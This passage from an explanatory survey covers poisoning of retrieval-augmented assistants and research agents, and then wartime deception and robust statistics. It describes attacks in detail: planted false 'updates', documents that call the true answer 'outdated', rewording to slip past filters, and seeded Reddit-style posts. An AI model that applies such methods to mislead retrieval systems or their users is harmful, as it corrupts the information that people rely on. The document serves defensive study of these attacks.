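| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 32% | 67% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 61% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 71% | 74% | 90% |

AstuteRAG helped protect every model and improved its accuracy on clean data, but it protected GPT-5.2 far better than Llama 3.3. The story in the false update clearly mattered. Against DeepSeek-V3.2 with AstuteRAG, simply stating the false answer succeeded 19 per cent of the time, while the full false update succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Naming specific authorities accounted for only seven points of that 42-point difference.

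A model's memory is least useful for questions about recent events, which are often the reason for searching. Wang and colleagues recommend that assistants also check whether they can trace a claimed update to a source and whether its dates make sense.

### Assistants that read more

The design of the system around the model matters as well as the model itself. Korn compared four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions from Natural Questions. The basic design retrieved ten passages once. The agent design could search again in different words. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argued towards a common answer. The recursive design wrote small programs to search and compare about 2,600 passages, including every passage from each article that seemed relevant.

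Korn planted one passage per question, either a plain false statement or a passage that dismissed the true answer as outdated. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| Design | Accuracy without attack | Success of plain false statement | Success of "outdated" claim | Median time per question |
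|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 49% | 82% | 6 seconds |
| Agent | 92% | 15% | 44% | 11 seconds |
| Debate | 57% | 45% | 46% | not comparable |
| Recursive | 92% | 16% | 24% | 80 seconds |

The agent seems the best choice for handling ordinary errors in a collection, since it resisted them as well as the recursive design did and took a fraction of the time. It was much weaker against the claim that other sources were out of date. When it gave the false answer, it repeated telltale words from the planted passages, such as "outdated", 63 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the basic design.

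The recursive design reads something closer to the whole literature on a topic than a sample of it. It may have resisted best because one planted passage among 2,600 carries little weight, or because it compared the passages more carefully. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Without any attack, the debate gave no definite answer to 41 per cent of the questions. Korn warns that this may partly reflect differences from the original version, but Wang and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-5.2, where a debate reduced accuracy on clean data from 77 to 36 per cent. The debate also took by far the most computing time in Korn's test, partly because its agents ran one after another.

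### Filtering documents and answering from each one separately

Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, screens documents between retrieval and answering. One filter groups the documents using a different encoder from the retriever's and keeps the largest group. Another discards any document whose opening words nearly repeat the question. An optional third filter uses a language model to check whether each document contradicts what the model learned in training.

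The researchers tested the first two filters against PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents for each question and GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without filters | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with filters | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Accuracy without filters or attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Accuracy with filters, under attack | 74% | 58% | 76% |

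Most of the improvement came from the filter for repeated questions, which alone reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4 per cent. But the filter detects a feature of one particular attack, and attackers can evade it by rewording the question. When they did, their documents ranked almost as high and the success rate rose to 32 per cent. The third filter reduced this to 15 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to a process that had taken about a third of a second.

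False updates could be even harder for TRIS to filter out. Its third filter keeps a contradictory document if it contains evidence of a legitimate update, and a false update imitates such evidence. Munir and colleagues did not test TRIS on false updates.

Certified aggregation gives a mathematical guarantee against planted documents, but only up to a stated number of them. In RobustRAG, the best-known version, the model answers the question from each document separately, and the system keeps only what enough of the answers have in common. A planted document can corrupt only its own answer, so if eight of ten documents lead to the true answer, the other two can't override them.

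Munir and colleagues tested a simplified RobustRAG, and attacks succeeded only 1 to 5 per cent of the time on the three sets of questions. The method needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. Its effect on accuracy is unclear because two tests with the same setting gave results that the researchers could not reconcile. Under attack, it answered 5 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly in a test of 100 questions and 53 per cent in a test of 30. HotpotQA is hard for this method because a single document may not contain the whole answer.

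### Accurate but one-sided documents

As in the radon survey, true evidence can mislead when an adversary selects it. Here the attacker plants accurate documents that support only one side of a controversy, rather than deleting evidence.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They planted two to seven documents per topic, either all for or all against. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after review, judged all 252 to be verifiable, supported by their sources and clearly one-sided. Another model scored each of the assistant's answers as +1 if in favour, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. The table shows the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8.

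| Planted share of the documents on a topic | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

At the highest level, the attacker's choice of side moved the average answer by 0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1. The answers of four models from other companies also moved in the attacker's direction.

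The proposed defence balances the sample by a fixed rule. A small classifier labels the retrieved documents, and the assistant receives two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to weigh both sides. At the highest level, the average score returned to +0.02 whichever side the attacker had chosen. The instruction alone had little effect, leaving scores of +0.26 and −0.29, because it can't add arguments that the assistant never retrieved. The classifier increased answering time by about 1.5 per cent on a graphics processor and 16 per cent on an ordinary processor.

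A fixed balance would itself mislead the model if nine studies in ten agreed and it was shown two on each side. Yang and colleagues chose questions without a generally accepted answer, so their main test could not reveal this problem. An assistant that used the rule more widely would first have to decide which questions are open.

### Posts that research agents find

Deep-research agents run many searches on the open web and write a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that on many everyday topics the searches keep returning the same few pages rather than a broad sample. Anyone can add to some of these pages, such as Reddit threads. In three open-source agents, sites with user-generated content supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for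 11 different questions about comparing products.

To simulate an attack without posting anything online, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results. For each topic, they invented something to promote, such as a restaurant, and added a recommendation of about 13 words to the search-result summary of one frequently retrieved page. That page came up in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and the invented name appeared in 22 to 37 per cent of all reports. The paper's headline range of 38 to 51 per cent counts only runs in which the page came up.

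Agents that read whole threads still included the invented name in 18 to 31 per cent of their reports. The researchers had added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, so the planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what an agent retrieved.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model, so newer ones may be harder to mislead. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' earlier searches, while a real attacker would have to estimate which pages come up. They did not attack any commercial service, because doing so would have put false material on the live web. In their count of citations, user-generated pages made up 12 per cent of those from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so the risk probably varies a good deal between products.

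Blocking sites with user-generated content stops this attack. In a test on one agent, it lowered the reports' average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score does not measure the loss of first-hand accounts, which people often want from such sites.

Automatic detection worked poorly. Filters that look for unnatural text did little better than chance, and they tended to rate the planted text as more natural than ordinary posts because it was more fluent. Comparing a report with a clean one on the same question did not help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two.

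There are signs of similar attacks in practice. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements said that people were already planting such content, and they changed how they moderated. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. In 10 per cent of cases, the agent's report mentioned a compound that does not exist.

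### Misleading evidence in automatic decisions

Some AI agents leave routine decisions, such as whether to allow an action, to small, fast models that choose from a fixed list of options. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading statements to the part of the input that outsiders can write, and left the original facts in place. The statements contained no commands and only made a wrong option look better supported.

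Across four benchmarks, the method changed an average of 72 per cent of the decisions of one fast model, jev-1.14, from right to wrong. On two of the benchmarks, it changed only 2 to 4 per cent of the decisions of Qwen-3.8-flash, which generates text in the usual way. The researchers designed the method for the fast models, so an attack designed for Qwen might change more of its decisions.

Systems often refer a decision to a person when the fast model has low confidence. This safeguard would have caught only about one in five of the changed decisions, because the model was usually confident in its mistakes. Later steps gave more protection. In two simulated workflows, the attack changed 59 and 45 per cent of the fast model's decisions but led to a violation in 24 and 17 per cent of tasks, partly because a larger model often refused to carry out the unauthorised action.

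### The Pravda network

The best-known real-world dispute about planted documents concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are aimed at search engines and AI systems, a strategy these researchers call LLM grooming.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots, when asked about 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only 5 per cent of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. They attributed most of these references to data voids, subjects on which reliable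 outlets have published little or nothing.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's questions included leading ones and requests from someone posing as a propagandist, so its figure measures how chatbots behave under pressure. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, though it also depends on which claims were selected. Both measurements are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind these chatbots.

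An adversary can also exploit a data void deliberately. If nobody else covers a subject, the adversary doesn't have to outrank or outargue honest sources, because the retriever has little else to return. Blocking known propaganda sites would remove their documents, but the void would remain until reliable outlets covered the subject. In the meantime, an assistant could tell the user how little evidence it had found.

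## Military intelligence: sources assumed to stay as reliable as they were

Intelligence analysts combine agents' reports, intercepted messages and aerial photographs to estimate what an enemy will do. They can rarely check a new report directly, so they judge it partly by how accurate its source has been. This gives an adversary who secretly controls a trusted agent an advantage over one who plants documents for a search assistant to find. The victim asks for the agent's reports and passes them on to commanders.

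Britain used this advantage against Germany in 1944. German intelligence assumed that agents who had been accurate would remain so. It also seems not to have seriously considered that Britain might have invented a whole network of agents.

### How GARBO earned German trust

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard, came out of his country's civil war loathing Nazism. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, Britain's Security Service, the British turned him away three times in 1941. He then persuaded German intelligence to recruit him as a spy in England. He moved to Lisbon instead and used a guidebook, reference books and magazines to write reports that seemed to come from London. He made mistakes, such as describing men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, but the Germans apparently did not notice.

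The British brought Pujol to London in April 1942 under the codename GARBO. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents by 1944, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. They wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each.

BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* notes that much of this material was genuine. The British could safely send the Germans true reports if they arrived too late to be used. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, GARBO wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde painted in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to warn the Germans. They regretted the delay and called his latest reports magnificent.

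According to the official history, which MI5 cites, German intelligence, at least in Spain, received so much from GARBO that it made no further attempt to get spies into Britain. It therefore had fewer agents who might have contradicted him.

### The invented army near Calais

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies tried to mislead Germany about where they would attack. They used a deception plan, FORTITUDE, to suggest attacks on Norway and the Pas de Calais and to exaggerate the forces available, according to *What's the context?* (2014), by British government historians. Calais was a convenient choice because Hitler already thought it the most likely landing place.

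The threat to Calais depended on an army group supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex under General Patton, with 11 divisions that did not exist. GARBO and the Germans in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between January and the landings. Many contained only fragments, which German analysts had to piece together themselves. Another double agent, Roman Czerniawski (BRUTUS), sent reports from an imaginary network of his own, and the Allies added physical deceptions. The Allies coordinated all of these sources, but the Germans saw them as separate sources that agreed.

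MI5 even arranged for GARBO to report the real invasion. He was to radio at 3 a.m. on 6 June that troops were leaving for France, too late for the Germans to benefit much. The German operator missed the appointment, which made GARBO look still more reliable, and GARBO complained angrily about the negligence.

On 9 June GARBO sent a long message saying that Patton's army had not moved and that the Normandy landings were a diversion before the main assault on Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August. On 29 July, seven weeks after his message, the assault on Calais had still not come, but the Germans told GARBO that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

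The Allies could also see that the deception was working. Google Arts & Culture describes a decrypted message showing that the German High Command believed the main invasion would come near Calais. A spammer gets the same kind of feedback by sending test messages to a filter.

It is hard to say how many of those divisions would have moved without GARBO, because Hitler already expected an attack on Calais, other deceptions supported the same story, and MI5 was describing its own success. MI5 gave more specific evidence in a report to Churchill four weeks after the landings, which stated that the Germans had at one time intended to move certain divisions from the Calais area to Normandy.

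### What a record of accuracy proves

A good record is strong evidence of a source's competence but poor evidence of its honesty. Suppose a competent, honest agent is right about 90 per cent of the facts that can later be checked, and a fraud who guesses is right about 50 per cent. Each correct report then multiplies the odds that the source is the competent agent by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and ten correct reports multiply them by about 357.

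The officers running a controlled agent know the truth, so they can make every checkable report correct. If an honest agent's reports are correct 90% of the time, each correct report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for honest against controlled. After ten correct reports the ratio is about 0.35, so a perfect record slightly favours the hypothesis that the agent is controlled.

Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, recommend that services keep revising each source's reliability, giving recent accuracy more weight than old accuracy and letting a rating drift back towards neutral unless new evidence supports it. This would help with an informer who had lost access to information, but probably not with GARBO, because the British kept supplying fresh, accurate reports. Giving credit only for true reports that arrive in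 time to be useful might help more. The letter about the convoy would then have earned GARBO no credit, and the British would have had to give away real secrets to build the same reputation.

A source's reliability can also depend on the subject. Pope and colleagues give the example of a former mafia hitman who is a good informer on some matters but not on any that might implicate his family. A controlled agent is unreliable on whatever the controllers most want to hide, and analysts can't detect this from the agent's record on other subjects.

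### A source that may be under enemy control

An analyst can allow for this possibility by including it in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the only question is whether the main attack will come at Calais or in Normandy. An honest agent reports "Calais" 90 per cent of the time if Calais is the target and 10 per cent of the time if it is not, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy controls the agent, and that a controlled agent always reports "Calais". The ratio becomes

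(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.92 / 0.28 = 3.3

If several agents belong to one network, the enemy controls either all of them or none. For n reports of "Calais" from that network, the ratio is

(0.8 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.2)

The last column of the table assumes that Calais and Normandy were equally likely beforehand.

| Reports of "Calais" from one network | Ratio if the network is certainly honest | Ratio with a 20% chance of control | Probability of control after the reports |
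|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 | 38% |
| 3 | 729 | 3.9 | 41% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 2.4 | 59% |

After the second report, each further report that agrees weakens the case for Calais. Ten honest agents who are each right 90 per cent of the time will all be right only 35 per cent of the time, while ten controlled agents will always agree. Complete agreement is therefore evidence that the agents are controlled, and reports from controlled agents provide no information about the target.

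The ratio falls further if the controllers always point away from the truth, as the British did. A controlled network then reports "Calais" only when the target is Normandy, so the 0.2 drops out of the numerator. The ratio is 2.9 with three reports, 1.4 with ten and 0.9 with fourteen, so fourteen reports count slightly against Calais.

An adversary who knows about this calculation can make some of the reports disagree, much as an attacker on a power grid can add realistic noise to false readings. If a controlled network reports "Calais" nine times in ten whatever the real target, its reports look just like those of an honest network when Calais is the target. The ratio then no longer falls as reports accumulate, but it can never exceed 5, which is 1 divided by the 20 per cent chance that the network is controlled.

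A report from a separate source strengthens the evidence much more than another report from the same network. If an honest and independent observer with a ratio of 9 also reports "Calais", the combined ratio rises from 3.9 for three network reports alone to about 35.

### Evidence that is too unanimous

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in problems that don't require an enemy. They imagined testing a Roman pot for a trace element that indicates British clay. Each test is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever the clay came from. If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British peaks after five tests, then falls back towards 50 per cent, because a long run of positive results suggests that the maker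 added the element.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the calculation to police identity parades, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. In a fair parade, a witness had about a 13 per cent chance of picking an innocent suspect and a 52 per cent chance of picking a guilty one. They assumed that witnesses in a biased parade would pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If 1 per cent of parades are biased and guilt is initially as likely as innocence, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

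An old rule of Jewish law had a similar effect. The Talmud states that a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members for ordinary capital cases, voted unanimously to convict.

The exact turning point depends on how common the hidden fault is, which an analyst rarely knows. Gunn and colleagues treated that rate as fixed, but in intelligence work the enemy chooses when to use a network it controls, and is most likely to use it when the analyst's side faces its most important decisions.

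### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The calculation for Calais works only if the analyst considers the possibility of enemy control. Richards Heuer, a methodology specialist at the CIA, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in the 1970s to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and drops items that fit every hypothesis equally well. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses, usually favours the one with the least evidence against it, and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items.

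A simple table for 9 June 1944 might look like this, with a plus for consistent and a minus for inconsistent.

| Evidence | Calais is the main target | Normandy is the main target, agents honest | Normandy is the main target, agents controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Allied force has landed in Normandy | − | + | + |
| Agents report an army waiting in Kent and Essex | + | − | + |
| The agents' earlier reports were accurate | + | + | + |

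Enemy control, the last column, is the only hypothesis with no evidence against it. Without that column, the other two hypotheses would be tied with one minus each. But enemy control can explain almost anything the agents report, so an analyst who only counts minuses could find deception everywhere. The analyst also needs to ask how likely enemy control was beforehand and how probable each item of evidence would be under it.

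Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, argue that ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive, because it encourages them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, when they should also ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that it is enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas may be common in an oil-producing country without any enrichment. A government could also release some to frighten its neighbours.

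Their version, ACH-CD, includes deception among the hypotheses and has the analyst estimate both probabilities. A computer then ranks possible observations by their likelihood ratios, which shows what a deceiver would most need to hide and where an analyst should look. A single false report might come from a double agent or from an agent who invented it for money. The method therefore also tries to separate coordinated deception from isolated faults by looking for a consistent pattern across many events and sources, which only coordinated deception should leave.

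*Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) shows how to turn an ACH table into a Bayesian network. Arrows run from each hypothesis to the evidence it bears on, and probabilities replace the pluses and minuses. A direct translation still treats the items of evidence as conditionally independent, which Valtorta and colleagues consider a particularly serious problem for rumours and deception. They solve it by adding intermediate variables. For Calais, the analyst could add a variable for who controls the spy network, with arrows to every report from that network.

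### Subjective logic

Pope and colleagues use subjective logic, which separates disbelief in a claim from not knowing. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.8 reports that something is likely, which counts as 0.6. The belief is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the disbelief is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The remaining 0.2 is uncertainty, because an unreliable report is not evidence that the opposite is true.

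When several sources report on the same thing, the method combines their opinions and the uncertainty shrinks. Pope and colleagues warn that hidden common sources would lead to double counting. For example, if two men invented 27 agents, each rated 0.8 for reliability, and had them all send the same report, the combined uncertainty would fall from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

Their version of ACH also keeps weak evidence that the original method would discard. A deceiver may fake the strongest indicators and hide the most revealing ones, but is less likely to control every minor detail. If many weak items contradict a few strong ones, the program reports low consistency, which may indicate deception or a missing hypothesis.

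Conflict and complete agreement can therefore both be signs of deception, depending on how many sources the adversary controls. An adversary who controls them all can produce too much agreement, while one who controls only the most important will leave contradictions among the rest. But honest evidence also sometimes conflicts or agrees, so an analyst who treats both as suspicious needs to know how often each occurs without deception.

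### The Battle of Midway

Stech and Elsässer tested their method on the Japanese plan to invade Midway Island in June 1942. American codebreakers and analysts had reconstructed more than 90 per cent of the plan. The Americans used false radio traffic to suggest that their aircraft carriers were still in the Southwest Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese fleet near Midway and sank four carriers.

During their exercises, Japanese planners had discussed the possibility of an ambush, but they considered the hypotheses one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence. Stech and Elsässer built a Bayesian network to show what the planners might have found with such a comparison. The table gives the probability of each American response, given the evidence Japan had at each date.

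| American response | Assumed beforehand | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Not surprised, and waits in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

Radio traffic suggested that American carriers were still in the South Pacific, but Japanese forces had last sighted them there on 17 May, an important clue that they might have left. The carriers also had no obvious objective there. In early June, American submarines and scout aircraft at Midway operated beyond their normal range.

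The 98 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. Raising a probability from 9 to 98 per cent requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 500. Yet when Stech and Elsässer counted the items in their ACH-CD table, nine supported an ambush and seven counted against it, while eight supported the response Japan expected and nine counted against that. Most of the increase therefore came from the probabilities they assigned, which they chose knowing how the battle ended. They also reported no comparison with battles in which nobody had set an ambush, so the example doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The example better supports the more modest conclusion that Japan had enough information to doubt its plan.

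Japan could also have tested the radio evidence. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have revealed that the carriers were no longer nearby. This kind of test is useful because a deceiver who has prepared false reports in advance still can't easily respond with a fleet that is somewhere else.

### Missing evidence

The lack of sightings after 17 May is negative evidence, the absence of something an analyst would expect to see if a hypothesis were true. Its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose Japanese patrols had a 70 per cent chance of sighting the carriers if they were in the South Pacific, and no chance if they were not. The lack of a sighting would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.3, and would reduce the odds that the carriers were there from 4:1 to 1.2:1. If the patrols had only a 5 per cent chance of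 finding them, the ratio would be 0.95 and the odds would fall only to 3.8:1.

*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included negative evidence as well as positive observations. People often overlook negative evidence because nobody reports something that did not happen. Listing the expected observations in advance makes the missing ones easier to notice.

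An adversary can also keep evidence from reaching an analyst. The defenders of Midway shot down the surveillance aircraft that came near the island, so the lack of sightings there was weak evidence that the carriers were elsewhere. The analyst has to consider why the information is missing. In this case, the loss of the aircraft was a possible sign that the Americans had something to hide.

### How people judge a possibly deceptive source

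Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, tested whether people reason correctly about deception when given all the necessary probabilities. They asked 180 people in Britain to judge whether a suspect was a mob hitman. The suspect had a 10 per cent chance of being the hitman before two police inspectors gave their reports. The inspectors were right 95 per cent of the time if honest, but there was a 10 per cent chance that both were working for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

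The correct probability of deception depends on whether the inspectors' reports are surprising:

- If both inspectors say the suspect is not the hitman, it falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, because honest inspectors would usually say this.
- If both say he is the hitman, it rises to about 52 per cent.
- If they disagree, it falls to zero, because corrupt inspectors would both tell the same lie.

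When both inspectors gave the expected answer, only 10 per cent of participants realised that deception had become less likely, and the average estimate of its likelihood went up. When the inspectors disagreed, the average estimate was about 25 per cent when it should have been zero. When both gave the surprising answer, participants did not become suspicious enough.

Participants did better after hearing from a forensic expert and an eyewitness, both independent of the inspectors. Between 56 and 77 per cent then correctly judged whether deception had become more or less likely, depending on the reports. They were members of the public who spent about nine minutes on the task, so trained analysts might do better.

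The same calculation shows why a deceiver benefits from confirming what the victim already believes. Suppose German analysts had thought Calais 70 per cent likely and given GARBO a 20 per cent chance of being a controlled agent who always named the wrong place. If an honest agent would be right 90 per cent of the time, correct reasoning after a single report of "Calais" would have lowered their suspicion of him to about 10 per cent.

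### War games against a deceptive opponent

RAID, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, tested whether a computer could fuse battlefield reports as well as people can. One part of the system looked for decoys, feints and hidden forces, and another predicted the enemy's next moves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments, held in 2005. Experienced players fought simulated urban battles lasting about two hours. The same commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts.

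The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff had been equally good, a result at least that favourable to RAID would still occur about one time in four. The games also did not test deception about positions, because both sides knew where all the forces were.

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes later games that were much closer to real conditions. The commander began with accurate observations of only about 20 per cent of the enemy force. Five or six specially trained players, typically retired officers, controlled that force and could hide, set ambushes and create false impressions as they liked. Because a fusion system's errors depend on how skilful the deceiver is, Kott and Milks compared RAID with a human staff that received the same kinds of information.

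Accuracy was measured by the radius at which circles around the estimated enemy positions contained half of the real ones. The radius was 76 metres or less in 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less in the same share of the staff's. It was 50 metres or less in 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates and 9.6 per cent of the staff's.

This is good evidence that RAID located hidden forces better than the staff did in these games, but weaker evidence that it resisted deception. The measure ignores the half of the enemy force that the estimates located worst, which may include the units that hid most successfully. Kott and Milks acknowledge that counting 60 per cent of the force instead of half could change the result. The enemy players also could not tell whether they faced RAID or a human staff, so they could not tailor a deception to RAID. Each game lasted about two hours, so no player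 could spend years building trust as GARBO did.

### Tests of whether ACH improves judgement

ACH is popular with intelligence agencies. Dhami et al. (2019) note that an American government manual and a British defence handbook both include it, which they find surprising because so few researchers have tested it. They also note that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more likely than others beforehand. This often applies to deception, which is usually rare.

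Tests of ACH have so far been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts recently trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who had not been. The trained group's probabilities were marginally less accurate and also less coherent, meaning they fitted the rules of probability less well. Earlier evaluations had treated the evidence as perfectly accurate, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence that varied in reliability and credibility. Across six experiments, ACH showed little or no overall benefit and some signs of harm, although parts of the method may still be useful.

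These experiments mainly measured bias and the quality of probability judgements, so they leave open whether ACH helps people detect deception. Listing enemy control as a hypothesis could be worthwhile even if filling in the rest of the table is not. But an agency has little reason to assume that ACH protects its analysts from deception.

### The cost of suspicion

An analyst who distrusts every source will reject true reports along with false ones. In the Calais example, three reports from a network with a 20 per cent chance of being controlled still favour Calais by a ratio of 3.9. Starting from even odds, an analyst who weights them correctly reaches an 80 per cent probability for Calais, while one who ignores them stays at 50 per cent. A deceiver can benefit from excessive suspicion if it leads the victim to dismiss a real warning.

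The CIA suffered from both too much suspicion and too little. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes how James Angleton, who headed CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, came to believe that Soviet deception was pervasive. For about a decade, officers suspected that the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was part of a master plot. Bruce, who later worked on deception at the CIA, thinks these suspicions rested on an exaggerated image of Soviet deception.

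After Angleton was forced to retire, many senior officers in the CIA's operations directorate resisted almost any claim of strategic deception, because the earlier suspicions had damaged their work. But the Soviet Union was hiding important facilities, including deep underground command centres at Chekov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, which it had disguised as research sites. An American Air Force group discovered their real purpose in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite and aerial images and looking for changes that did not fit.

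## General methods for limiting the harm of false inputs

Some defences suit only one kind of system, such as secured meters on a power grid or ground radar for aircraft. In a wider range of systems, designers can limit how far any one input moves the result, rely on honest sources to outnumber dishonest ones, or include the adversary in the statistical model. Each method gives a guarantee under stated conditions but usually makes the system perform slightly worse when nobody is attacking it.

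### Contamination and the breakdown point

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of bad data in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the readings comes from the distribution the analyst assumes, F, and the remaining share ε (epsilon) comes from some other distribution, G:

distribution of readings = (1 − ε) × F + ε × G

The analyst knows nothing about G, which may describe readings from broken instruments or readings that an adversary has chosen. A robust estimate stays near the truth whatever G is.

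The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of readings an adversary must control to move it as far as they like. Suppose eleven thermometers measure the temperature of a room. Nine read 20 degrees, and two that an adversary controls read 200. The mean is 52.7 and the median is 20. If the adversary changes the two false readings to 2,000, the mean rises to 380 and the median stays at 20. A single false reading can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is close to zero when there are many thermometers. The adversary must control six of the eleven thermometers to move the median any distance, so the median's breakdown point is about one half. No method that treats all the thermometers alike can do better, because a false majority can look like an honest one.

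An adversary who controls a share of the inputs below the breakdown point can still do limited damage. Suppose the honest thermometers have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and all the false ones read too high. An adversary with 10 per cent of the thermometers moves the median by about 0.14 degrees, and one with 40 per cent moves it by almost 1 degree. If the adversary controls the same share of any new thermometers, adding more reduces the random error but not this shift.

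The median is also less precise when no thermometer gives false readings. With normal errors, it takes about 57 per cent more readings to match the precision of the mean. The Huber loss, which Azar and colleagues used on the cash-transfer data, is a compromise between the two. It squares small residuals, but its penalty for larger ones grows only linearly, which caps each reading's pull on the estimate. At its usual setting, it needs only about 5 per cent more readings than the mean.

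These methods fail when the false inputs don't stand out. The original attack on power grids leaves every residual unchanged, so the Huber loss has no unusually large residual to discount. The radon attack deleted a few true records, and the ones that remained were genuine.

### Heavy-tailed and tempered likelihoods

A Bayesian system can limit a reading's pull by changing the likelihood, the probability of the reading for each possible truth. Under a normal distribution, large errors are so improbable that a distant reading pulls the estimate strongly towards it, in proportion to its residual. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, treats large errors as rare but possible. For a residual r, its pull is

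pull = (ν + 1) × r / (ν × s² + r²)

where s is the typical size of an error and ν (nu) sets how heavy the tails are. The pull grows with r at first, peaks at r = s√ν, and then falls towards zero. If s is 1 degree and ν is 4, the two readings of 200 move the most probable temperature from 20 to only 20.005.

An adversary who knew the formula would choose less extreme false readings. A reading pulls the estimate most when it is 2 degrees away, so two false readings of about 22.2 degrees would move the estimate by 0.22 degrees, more than forty times as far as two readings of 200 would. Even so, they would move the mean about twice as far.

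A heavy-tailed likelihood also discounts accurate readings that are unexpected. If a fire starts in one corner of the room, the two thermometers beside it may be the only ones that show it, and the system will give their readings almost no weight.

Tempering weakens all the evidence instead. The analyst raises each likelihood ratio to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁^η × LR₂^η × … × LRₙ^η

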